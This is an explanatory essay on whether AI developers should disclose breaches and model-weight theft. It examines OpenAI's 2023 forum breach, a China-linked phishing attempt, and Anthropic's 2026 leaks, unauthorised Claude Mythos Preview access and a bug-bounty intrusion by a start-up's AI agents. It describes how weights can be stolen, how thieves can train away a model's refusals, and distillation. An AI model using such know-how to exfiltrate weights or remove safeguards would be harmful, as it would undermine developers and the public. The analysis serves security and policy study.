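# Whether AI developers should publicly disclose security breaches and weight theft

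## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and who can be told

A security breach at an AI developer is unauthorised access to the developer's systems or information. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold models, the methods behind them, staff correspondence and user data that criminals, competitors and foreign governments would like to have. When a developer finds or suspects an intruder, it has to decide whom to tell. Several US states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to report certain incidents to a government body, but much of the decision remains with the company. In 2023, for example, OpenAI kept a breach from the public.

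Whether telling anyone does any good depends a lot on what the intruder took.

### What an intruder can take

The most valuable thing a thief can take is a model's weights, a very large file of the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one costs far less. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the numbers fit into. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

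Someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy and leaves the original working, so the theft could go unnoticed, as the trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. The developer also can't get the copy back. Bengio and colleagues make this point about weights that developers publish on purpose. Hosting sites can take down the copies they host, but nobody can reach the ones that people have already saved elsewhere. A thief is also likely to use the model less responsibly than the developer would, because a thief can train away the refusals and other safeguards and faces none of the legal and commercial pressure that makes a company careful.

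*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists several parties harmed by weight theft: the developer's business, the country whose technological lead shrinks, and the wider public if the thief redistributes a version without safeguards. The developer may discover the theft itself, but the others will know only if someone tells them.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. But developers had by then lost control of the weights of a few models, and RAND counts at least one of these models among the most capable of its time.

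A thief can also take algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how a developer designs and trains its models, such as the shape of a network, a recipe for cleaning data or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that rivals would want these secrets because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A rival that steals the methods can therefore spend less to reach the same performance.

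A thief who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately, whereas stolen methods improve every model the thief later trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An outsider who had obtained this technique before it was published would not have had a usable model, but would have gained a lasting advantage in training new ones.

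Methods are also much harder to guard than weights. A developer can watch for a transfer of weights because they run to terabytes, while a method may fit into a sentence. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 said that some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, suspects that protecting a large share of such ideas would cost too much, and would rather concentrate on the weights. A developer that finds an intruder in its documents can list those documents in a breach notice, but it can hardly say what the intruder understood, or whether a competitor would have had the same idea a month later anyway.

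Brundage's list of things to protect also includes source code, product plans, and customers' data and identities. Source code contains many of the algorithmic secrets in working form. Anyone who obtains it can also search it for flaws to use in a second break-in, so its theft concerns everyone who runs the same software. A single thread of internal messages may include a training method, an unannounced product and a remark about a security hole, and the company may need weeks to find out which of these the intruder read.

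A warning is most obviously useful when customer data is stolen. A customer who hears of a breach can change a password, replace an access key and alert its own clients. It cannot take back the contents of a confidential conversation with a chatbot, but it can watch for blackmail attempts. By contrast, no outsider can change, cancel or recall stolen model weights. The usual argument for breach notices is that people who are told can protect themselves, and applying it to weight theft requires specifying who would act on the news and how.

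Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in or access to its weights. It involves training another model on the original's outputs, which anyone with an account can collect. Brundage thinks distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful, but doubts that it always produces a model as good as the original.

### How well the weights are protected

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that people now use to rate how well model weights are protected. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. An SL4 system can probably withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. An SL5 system could plausibly claim to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but in 2024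 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve this level. In its announcement of the scale, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur had less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state had more than an 80 percent chance.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching SL3, the middle of the scale, and treats six to twelve months as a feasible time for the work. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify this, but there is some support on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*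 quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices and places them short of a full SL3. Anthropic conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its protections would not be enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods.

A capable state could quite possibly steal a leading model's weights today, and the public is least likely to hear about thefts by this kind of attacker. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most such intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

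### Audience, time and detail

After a breach, a developer makes three decisions about disclosure, and it can make each one separately. People tend to ask only whether the company disclosed the breach or kept it secret.

A developer that has been breached can choose whom to tell. The narrowest audience is its own staff and board, who can change how they work and hold the managers to account. Next are the affected parties, such as customers whose data the intruder saw. The developer can also warn other developers so that they can check their own systems. *The Zero-Day Monster*, by aicentral, cites a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing intelligence about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another option is a confidential report to a government body that does not publish it. The developer may get useful information in return,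 since governments hold classified intelligence about attackers that AI companies cannot see, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Public disclosure reaches everyone, including the intruder, who then knows that the developer has noticed. The developer also cannot withdraw a public statement, whereas it can stop briefing an agency.

A developer can disclose a breach when it suspects one, when it confirms one, or after fixing the vulnerability. Waiting for confirmation is often responsible when customer records are involved, but for weights it can mean never disclosing, because a careful thief may leave no proof. Waiting for a fix resembles the usual handling of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Researchers who find one commonly tell the maker before they tell the public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used that comparison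 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) to argue that a developer can disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly without announcing them as soon as it finds them. METR was writing about capabilities rather than break-ins, but the reasoning about timing applies to both. It applies less well to stolen weights because repairing the developer's network does nothing about the copy the thief already has, whereas a patch closes a software flaw.

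A developer also chooses how much detail to give. A statement can cover the fact of a breach, its scope, the method of entry or the culprit. Customers need to know the scope. Another developer's security team needs to know the method and can usually do without the scope. A government wants to know the culprit, but attribution (working out who carried out an intrusion, and how sure one can be) often takes the longest to establish and carries the most diplomatic weight.

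Security information can be shared with some people and kept from others, as an episode from early December 2026 shows, although it began with a discovery rather than a breach. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that leading AI companies had privately alerted the US government to unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. The National Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks, then publicly told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. A US official would not name the companies, and nobody published the weaknesses. The agency and two other federal offices added that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

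The companies told the government first, in private. The public heard later, before most systems had been repaired, and received only the basic fact and an instruction. The warning gave no method for breaking codes, which mattered all the more because, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* pointed out, a thief might try to steal such findings from the companies that made them. The warning also withheld the companies' names, but Gupta's account of the Financial Times report, which came out two days after the warning, attributes the code-breaking work to OpenAI and Anthropic.

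### The considerations in dispute

Five considerations come up in debates about how widely a developer should disclose a breach. Each usually favors either wider or narrower disclosure, but can favor the opposite.

- Proliferation signalling is what an announcement tells third parties: that a copy of the weights exists outside the developer and they could seek it out, or simply that such a theft can succeed. It usually counts in favour of silence, but a thief who means to sell the copy will advertise it anyway, and then silence mainly keeps the defenders ignorant.
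- National-security equities are a government's own interests in how a developer handles the breach, such as watching an intruder who believes that nobody has noticed, or protecting the source that gave the intruder away. They usually weigh against publicity, except when the government needs a great many organisations to act at once, as it did over encryption.
- Market effects, such as departing customers or a falling share price, push a company towards silence, and Brundage remarks that a hacked company may pay no price at all if the public never finds out. That is also a reason to require disclosure, since a company that never pays has less cause to spend on security, and shareholders (Anthropic, CBS News reports, has recently acquired public ones) would be trading without a fact they would want.
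- Warning other developers favours disclosure, at least to peers, because the companies run some of the same software and an intruder can try the same method twice. The difficulty is that a warning precise enough to be useful also describes the hole, and a recipient may let it slip before everyone has closed theirs.
- Public trust usually favours openness, and METR argues that where developers impose risks on the public, the public deserves to know what they are doing about them. METR also grants that transparency sometimes costs security, and a company that announces every suspicion and later withdraws half of them may end up with less trust than it started with.

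## OpenAI's undisclosed breach of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of the company's AI technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board of directors, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

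Most of this account comes from two people who knew about the incident and spoke to the Times anonymously. They described what the hacker reached, what happened at the meeting, why the executives kept quiet and the decision not to call the FBI. The Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time, as it told its readers. But OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, confirmed the breach and the notice to the board on the record when she referred to "this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board".

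The Times's sources said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. If so, the breach exposed algorithmic secrets but not model weights. It is unclear how valuable the secrets were, since a forum thread can contain anything from routine complaints to the recipe for a training run. Some later reports are more reassuring than the original. The subheading of SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) says that, according to the company, nobody accessed source code or customer data. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) says training data and algorithms were also believed safe. The Times reported nothing about source code or training data, and it's hard to see how a hacker could take design details without exposing any algorithms.

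### The executives' reasons

The two sources told the Times that the executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, the sources said, because they thought the break-in was the work of a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign government.

OpenAI was well placed to check whether the hacker had taken customer data. It could read the forum, and it may have had logs of what the hacker opened. Employees discussing their work might well have mentioned a customer by name, so someone would have had to go through the posts, but a company can complete that task. If a proper review found no customer data, the usual argument for a breach notice does not apply, because customers had nothing to protect.

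Some outsiders still had a stake in the stolen material. Microsoft had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI and built OpenAI's products into its core businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Someone who learns how OpenAI designs its models has taken something Microsoft was paying for, even if no stolen message mentions Microsoft. The Times did not report whether OpenAI told Microsoft, its largest partner, about the breach.

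The belief that the hacker was a private individual is much less well supported. "No known ties" describes what OpenAI had found by April 2023, a few months at most after the intrusion. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the material would try to look like a lone hacker or would hire one, and a hired hacker may look exactly like a private individual with no known ties to a government. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity executive, told ITPro in an interview about the breach that both state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies. OpenAI may have had better evidence than the two sources passed on, such as the hacker's name or messages exchanged with the hacker. That would make the belief more credible, but the published account offers no such evidence.

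Even if the hacker was a private individual, as the executives believed, the breach could still have threatened national security, because a private individual can sell stolen information to a foreign government or post it online, where any government can read it.

Some employees drew a different lesson. According to GZERO Media, which covers international politics, they reasoned that if a private individual could get into OpenAI's systems, so could a foreign adversary like China. This concern about the company's defences holds even if the stolen material was worthless. Stopping a lone hacker probably takes no more than SL1 or SL2, the bottom two levels of RAND's security scale. So the more confident OpenAI was that the hacker had acted alone, the more worried it should have been about the forum's security.

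In OpenAI's defence, a company can reasonably guard its staff forum less tightly than its model weights, because employees need to be able to talk to each other. A capable state may also have had ways in other than the forum, so OpenAI perhaps learned little new from the breach about its exposure to China.

United Nations University gave another motive in its commentary on the breach, writing that OpenAI kept quiet "to avoid unnecessary alarm". The Times's sources did not mention this, so it should not count as one of the company's reasons.

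### Silence towards the FBI and silence towards the public

Accounts of the case tend to treat OpenAI's decisions not to tell the public and not to tell the FBI as one. SecurityWeek, for example, wrote that OpenAI told neither because no customer or partner data had been stolen and because it saw no threat to national security. The Times reported the absence of customer data only as a reason for not telling the public. It would be a poor reason for not telling the FBI, which can investigate the theft of trade secrets even when no customer data is taken.

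The only remaining justification for not telling the FBI is that OpenAI's executives believed no state was involved, but the FBI was the obvious organisation to test that belief. It could have drawn on classified intelligence, and might have recognised the hacker's methods or infrastructure from another case. The executives relied on their own conclusion and gave law enforcement no chance to correct it.

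If OpenAI was wrong about who the intruder was, a foreign intelligence service would have had the company's design discussions from early 2023. The FBI would have had no reason to look for the same intruder at Google or Anthropic, and OpenAI would have planned its repairs against the wrong kind of attacker. The intruder might also have kept another way in and stayed for years, as RAND says top-tier state attackers usually do.

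The risk that OpenAI had misidentified the intruder was a strong reason to report the breach to the FBI, but only a weak reason to tell the public. A confidential report to the FBI would have helped address that risk. A public announcement would have helped very little, and it could have done harm by letting the intruder know that OpenAI had noticed the break-in and blamed somebody else.

When a company calls the FBI, investigators ask for records and interviews, the company loses some control over what happens next, and the news can leak. But OpenAI had already accepted a larger risk of leaks by telling its staff at an all-hands meeting. The Times's sources did not report that the executives worried about any of these drawbacks, which seem minor compared with the possibility of missing a foreign intelligence operation.

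The decision not to tell the public is easier to defend. Members of the public could not have protected themselves against the theft of OpenAI's design ideas. An announcement would also have revealed that the staff forum contained such ideas and that one person had accessed them. That would have been a modest form of proliferation signalling, and it might have helped the hacker find a buyer.

This defence weakens with time. Once OpenAI had closed the hole, a statement that left out the method of entry would have given other hackers little help. The stolen ideas were also going out of date. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, then after fifteen months a developer using the newest methods would need only about 27 percent as much as one using the old ones. Some of the stolen ideas may have stayed useful for longer, but by early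 2024 OpenAI could have published a short account of the breach with little risk to its security.

Disclosure would have helped public trust, because outsiders could have compared OpenAI's statements about security with at least one real event. United Nations University commented that the silence might raise questions about OpenAI's openness and its responsibility to inform the public about risks. SecurityWeek called the breach relatively insignificant but added that "we must assume that it was no worse than the firm told its employees", since nobody outside OpenAI could verify this. A company that announces a small breach can explain why it is small and answer questions while the evidence is fresh. OpenAI had to make that case fifteen months later, after choosing to keep the incident quiet.

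OpenAI does not appear to have broken any law. A week after the Times report, Pallardy (2024), in *OpenAI's 2023 Breach Raises Questions About AI Industry Transparency*, pointed out that the company had no duty to disclose the breach because it was private. It had no public shareholders to inform, and it said no customer data was involved. The state reporting laws came later. In 2023 the executives were free to stay silent, but that doesn't settle whether they should have.

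### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The best-known internal critic was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Times reported that after the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

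Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that he wrote an internal memo in 2023 describing OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After "a major security incident occurred" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy that he had done so. The board had apparently been pressing them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning, and he said that someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

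OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything the human brain can do. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He told Patel that colleagues did this all the time and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed the company on what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders.

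He says the company told him that it was firing him, rather than warning him, because of the earlier warning over the security memo. Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised, "and this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with his descriptions of its security.

The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI may regard the leak as the cause of the dismissal, while Aschenbrenner could be right that a previous warning made the penalty harsher. SecurityWeek judged that the memo was more likely the real reason, but it had no evidence beyond the story already circulating. Outsiders have little evidence besides what Aschenbrenner and OpenAI have said.

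Most coverage overlooked whether Aschenbrenner was at OpenAI when it dealt with the forum breach. Bourgeois said that the company had done so, and had told the board, before he joined. Other evidence fits this. Fortune (2025) puts his time at OpenAI at a year, and he told Patel that he left just before his equity "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest, usually after twelve months. He was fired in the spring of 2024, so a stay of just under a year would mean he arrived around or after the April 2023 staff meeting.

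But Aschenbrenner described an incident a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. If he joined after the forum breach, he must have meant a different incident. The Times treated his remark on the podcast as an allusion to the forum breach. Patel's transcript does not identify the incident, and it has a footnote withdrawing a link because the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. He may have misremembered the order of events, or Bourgeois may have had the dates wrong. Or OpenAI may have had another major security incident in 2023 that neither he nor the company identified in these accounts. Kolochenko, who knew only what the press had reported, also thought there was a strong possibility that the forum breach was not the only one.

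The dispute matters for disclosure whichever incident Aschenbrenner meant. OpenAI could say that it told its board about the forum breach, and that might be enough for a breach with no outside victims. But it is enough only if the board can also hear from people other than the managers whose security failed. If OpenAI officially warned Aschenbrenner for sending a security memo to board members, as he describes, the warning would discourage other employees from sending such memos.

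### Questions from the Senate

On 22 July 2024, less than three weeks after the Times report on the hack, U.S. senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their twelve questions were mostly about safety testing and the agreements that restricted what former employees could say. They cited the Times report when they asked how OpenAI meant to prevent "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity.

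The senators did not ask why OpenAI had kept the breach quiet, whom it had told or whether there had been others. This is a strange omission, because their letter stressed that the public must be able to trust the company's security. They also reminded Altman of the voluntary safety and security commitments that OpenAI and other developers had made to the White House in July 2023, three months after OpenAI told its staff about the breach. The Times reported only that law enforcement had not heard about it, so White House officials may have known. If they did not, they accepted OpenAI's security commitments without being told that it had recently been hacked.

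Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to Bloomberg, his letter said the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage", repeated a promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and promised not to enforce most non-disparagement agreements. It also pointed to a new safety and security committee. Bloomberg reported no explanation of the breach, and the senators' wording had not required one. Members of Congress had similar trouble getting information from OpenAI in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Representative Pat Ryan complained that the company had refused to tell him whether it knew of other cases like a recent incident.

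In September 2024, William Saunders told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that during his three years on OpenAI's technical staff, there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

Saunders did not claim that anyone had actually bypassed the controls, and he did not connect the weakness to the forum breach. But his testimony makes it less reassuring that the hacker reportedly never reached the systems where OpenAI keeps its models. If hundreds of employees could have bypassed the controls, a hacker who took over the right employee's account might have been able to as well. The forum hacker may have been nowhere near such an account, but the company's messages and its models were perhaps less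 separate than the phrase "internal forum" suggests.

Saunders attached an open letter he had signed with other current and former employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that the companies hold much non-public information about the adequacy of their protective measures, with only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity. The 2023 breach illustrates the problem, because if OpenAI had no duty to report it, an employee who told the FBI or a senator would have been exposing a lawful decision and might have had little protection from retaliation.

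### How dangerous a stolen model was in 2024

All this criticism assumes that OpenAI had technology that would be dangerous if stolen, which many people in the industry doubted in mid-2024. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told the Times in June that the company had considered whether its latest technology could be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. "Our answer is, 'No, probably not,'" she said. She added that it might speed something up for a bad actor later on, but called that very speculative. The Times also cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine.

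If Amodei was right, OpenAI's executives were right to treat the incident as a business loss rather than an emergency, because a hacker could hardly do more damage with a few design details from early 2023 than with a whole model from 2024.

Amodei was judging the models of mid-2024, though, so her answer can't be applied to later ones. Anthropic's models were far more capable by 2026, when the company faced an intrusion into its business systems. Her answer also doesn't cover stolen methods, which a thief can still use in later, more dangerous models if nothing better has replaced them by then. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, argued more broadly for caution at an event in June 2024, saying that people should take even worst cases with a relatively low probability seriously if their impact would be high.

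OpenAI could have accepted Amodei's view and still called the FBI. Even if its executives did not think the stolen details were dangerous, the chance that they were wrong about who had them was reason enough to report the theft.

### The phishing attempt that OpenAI did disclose

On 9 October 2024 OpenAI announced that a group with apparent links to China had tried to break into its employees' computers. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), which takes its title from security researchers' name for the group, describes the attempt. The attackers used spear phishing, which means sending emails tailored to particular people to trick them into opening a malicious file. They posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening it would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages and, in the background, installed software that let the attackers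 run commands, take screenshots and copy data.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source in May 2024. Its security team contacted the employees believed to be targets and found that existing controls had kept the messages out of their corporate inboxes. The attackers had also written to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally cover. OpenAI said the attempts on both kinds of account failed, but it explained how it knew this only for the corporate ones. While investigating, it also found and banned ChatGPT accounts that the group was using for programming and research into software flaws.

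The campaign was already public by then. The email security company Proofpoint had described it in May and counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to a single leading American AI organisation that it did not name. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) covered the findings on 17 May. So other companies could read about the attackers' methods within weeks, and about five months later they learned that the target was OpenAI. OpenAI had received its tip before the Times report appeared and before Kwon answered the senators' question about foreign adversaries.

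The announcement shows that OpenAI was willing to discuss an attack publicly without being sure who was behind it. Proofpoint had found signs of Chinese-speaking operators but could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary" and credited the assessment to a source it considered credible. It could have described the 2023 hacker just as carefully.

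There is little more to conclude from the contrast. The phishing had failed, so OpenAI had no breach to admit and could present the story as a success for its defences. Proofpoint had already published most of the details. OpenAI had also begun issuing regular reports on the misuse of its models, which gave it a convenient place for the story. The phishing attempt was the first of eleven case studies in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), and the rest were about people using ChatGPT for hacking or propaganda. The attempt still made headlines, and Fiegerman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that it had revived concerns about Beijing's interest in American AI secrets.

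The criticism in July may have persuaded OpenAI to be more open, but a company that publicises only failed attacks would have behaved the same way. Only OpenAI's response to a successful break-in that no outsider had yet reported could show which explanation is right.

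## Anthropic's leaks and intrusions in 2026

Between March and October 2026, outsiders obtained unpublished files, source code and staff messages from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. They also used a model that the company was withholding from the general public. Each time, a journalist or an outside researcher revealed the incident. No evidence has emerged that anyone took model weights, but the public mostly has to rely on Anthropic to know whether anyone did.

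### Two accidental publications in March

The first exposure came to light on 26 March. Anthropic had misconfigured its web content management system, which left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone, according to the blog of the company Digital Applied. Some of the files described an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, and Anthropic warned in internal documents that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) was the first to report that the model existed.

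Five days later Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, that included a file meant only for its own engineers. Companies usually compress a program's code before they publish it, and this file, called a source map, let anyone recover the readable source. It revealed about 512,000 lines of code that made up Claude Code's harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and controls which actions need the user's permission. Outside security researchers spotted the file on the morning of 31 March, according to Cursiv News' *Anthropic's Week of Leaks*.

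Anthropic reportedly called the second exposure a packaging error and not a security breach. Digital Applied also blames human error for both exposures, but calls them "two breaches in five days".

Outsiders could check the scope of the code leak because anyone could download and read the file. They could learn much less about the web files. Fortune knew what it had found, but only Anthropic's server records could show who else had copied the files and when.

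Once Claude Code's source code had leaked, Anthropic had little reason to keep quiet about it. Competitors and hackers could already get the code, so an announcement gave them almost no new information. But users had reason to know that attackers could now search the code for flaws.

### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic released the model as Claude Mythos Preview to only a limited group of organisations, because it was very good at finding software flaws. Mozilla said it had used the preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

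Bloomberg then reported that members of an online forum had been using the model without permission (SiliconANGLE, 22 April 2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It also used details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, to locate the model.

The group gained access on the day the model debuted, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune dates the debut to February, but the files that leaked on 26 March still described the model as unreleased, so the group had access for less than four weeks before Bloomberg's report.

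Anthropic responded that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned about the group from Bloomberg, although it may have already known and preferred not to say so.

Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the group had access. The source also said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. A demonstration can't prove that, and people describing their own unauthorised access have a reason to make it sound harmless. Anthropic or the vendor could have checked the claim against the group's prompts, if either had kept records of them.

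The group used the model without obtaining its weights, so Anthropic could end the access by cancelling credentials, but it could not undo what the group had already done. Anyone who had found a serious flaw in a widely used program during those weeks could still exploit it, and anyone who had saved enough of the model's answers could use them for distillation.

An expert told Fortune that if a random Discord forum had gained access to the model, China already had. This was a guess, and the same expert was unsure how much of the model's supposed danger was marketing. But the public learned about the Discord group only because one of its members, or someone close to them, talked to a journalist, and a foreign intelligence service with the same access would have kept quiet.

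### Cathedral's test in October

On 26 October the Washington Post reported that a start-up called Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises the Post's article, which drew on a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral was a few months old, and its founders had worked at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

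Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's software directly and failed. They then turned to the sales and administration software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found flaws in this software. In less than twelve hours, not counting the days of failed attempts, the agents had found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

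Cathedral told Anthropic and the makers of the software about its findings in early October, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic informed federal officials and switched off the affected services, restoring them only after the makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. The public learned of the findings about three weeks after Anthropic did, apparently once the flaws were fixed, and nobody published the names of the software makers. The Post's article would therefore have given an attacker little usable information.

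Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. The company said it had no sign of anyone else using the same flaws, and that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

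Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI-driven cybersecurity to the US government and to businesses, so a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public, so it had a reason to seem secure.

The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI start-up Cognition, to review Cathedral's findings. He thought that Cathedral had found something serious and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better. He added that connecting other companies' applications to internal systems is an industry-wide problem. Stamos works for neither Cathedral nor Anthropic, so his opinion is the best independent evidence that the test was more than a publicity stunt.

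### An official's alarm and Anthropic's reply

An anonymous senior Trump administration official said that Cathedral's report had circulated within the government and raised national-security concerns. The official compared Anthropic's technology to nuclear weapons in importance and was surprised at how quickly the researchers had reached the developer's data. If "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the official said, "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* disputes this description of Cathedral, citing its founders' experience and its work on military cyber operations.

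The administration was not neutral. Three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral, according to Inc. Russia, and the administration was working with the company to model AI-related attacks. One of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and, Yildirim notes, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's public falling-out with Anthropic. These ties are a reason to discount the official's tone, but they don't affect the facts that Anthropic confirmed.

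The official was probably right that Chinese intelligence could find flaws like these, since it has far more people and time than a start-up. But using them would have been harder for Chinese intelligence than for Cathedral, which had permission to attack and didn't need to hide. A spy who wants to stay for months has to avoid setting off alarms.

Anthropic addressed these alarms in its answer to the Post, saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," and that it "shut off their access the same day". Outsiders can't tell whether that was the day its monitoring noticed the activity, which would mean its defences cut the intrusion short, or the day Cathedral reported its findings, which would mean Anthropic closed the access only after the intruder had described it.

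On either reading, Cathedral's agents had time to find salaries and meeting transcripts. Infobae points out that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping one. Anthropic also said it had flagged only "some" of the activity, so its monitoring missed the rest or noticed it too late.

### The October test and OpenAI's 2023 breach

Like the hacker who got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023, Cathedral reached employees' discussions of the technology they were building. Each company said or believed that the intruder had not accessed its models. Anthropic's Slack messages may have been more valuable because its 2026 models were far more capable than anything OpenAI had in early 2023.

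The main difference from the OpenAI breach is that Anthropic knew who the intruder was. It could ask Cathedral what it had copied, hold it to the programme's rules and, if necessary, take it to court. OpenAI's executives only believed that their hacker was a private individual, and they had no power over whoever it was. They needed the FBI's help more than Anthropic did in October, but OpenAI did not call the FBI, while Anthropic informed federal officials.

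The public learned of the 2026 break-in after about three weeks, but didn't learn of the OpenAI breach for more than a year. Anthropic deserves little credit for the shorter delay, because the news came from Cathedral's draft report. Anthropic may or may not have published its own account later. A security company gains customers by publicising a successful break-in, and a hostile intruder has no such motive. The quick disclosure in October is therefore weak evidence about how soon the public would hear of a real theft.

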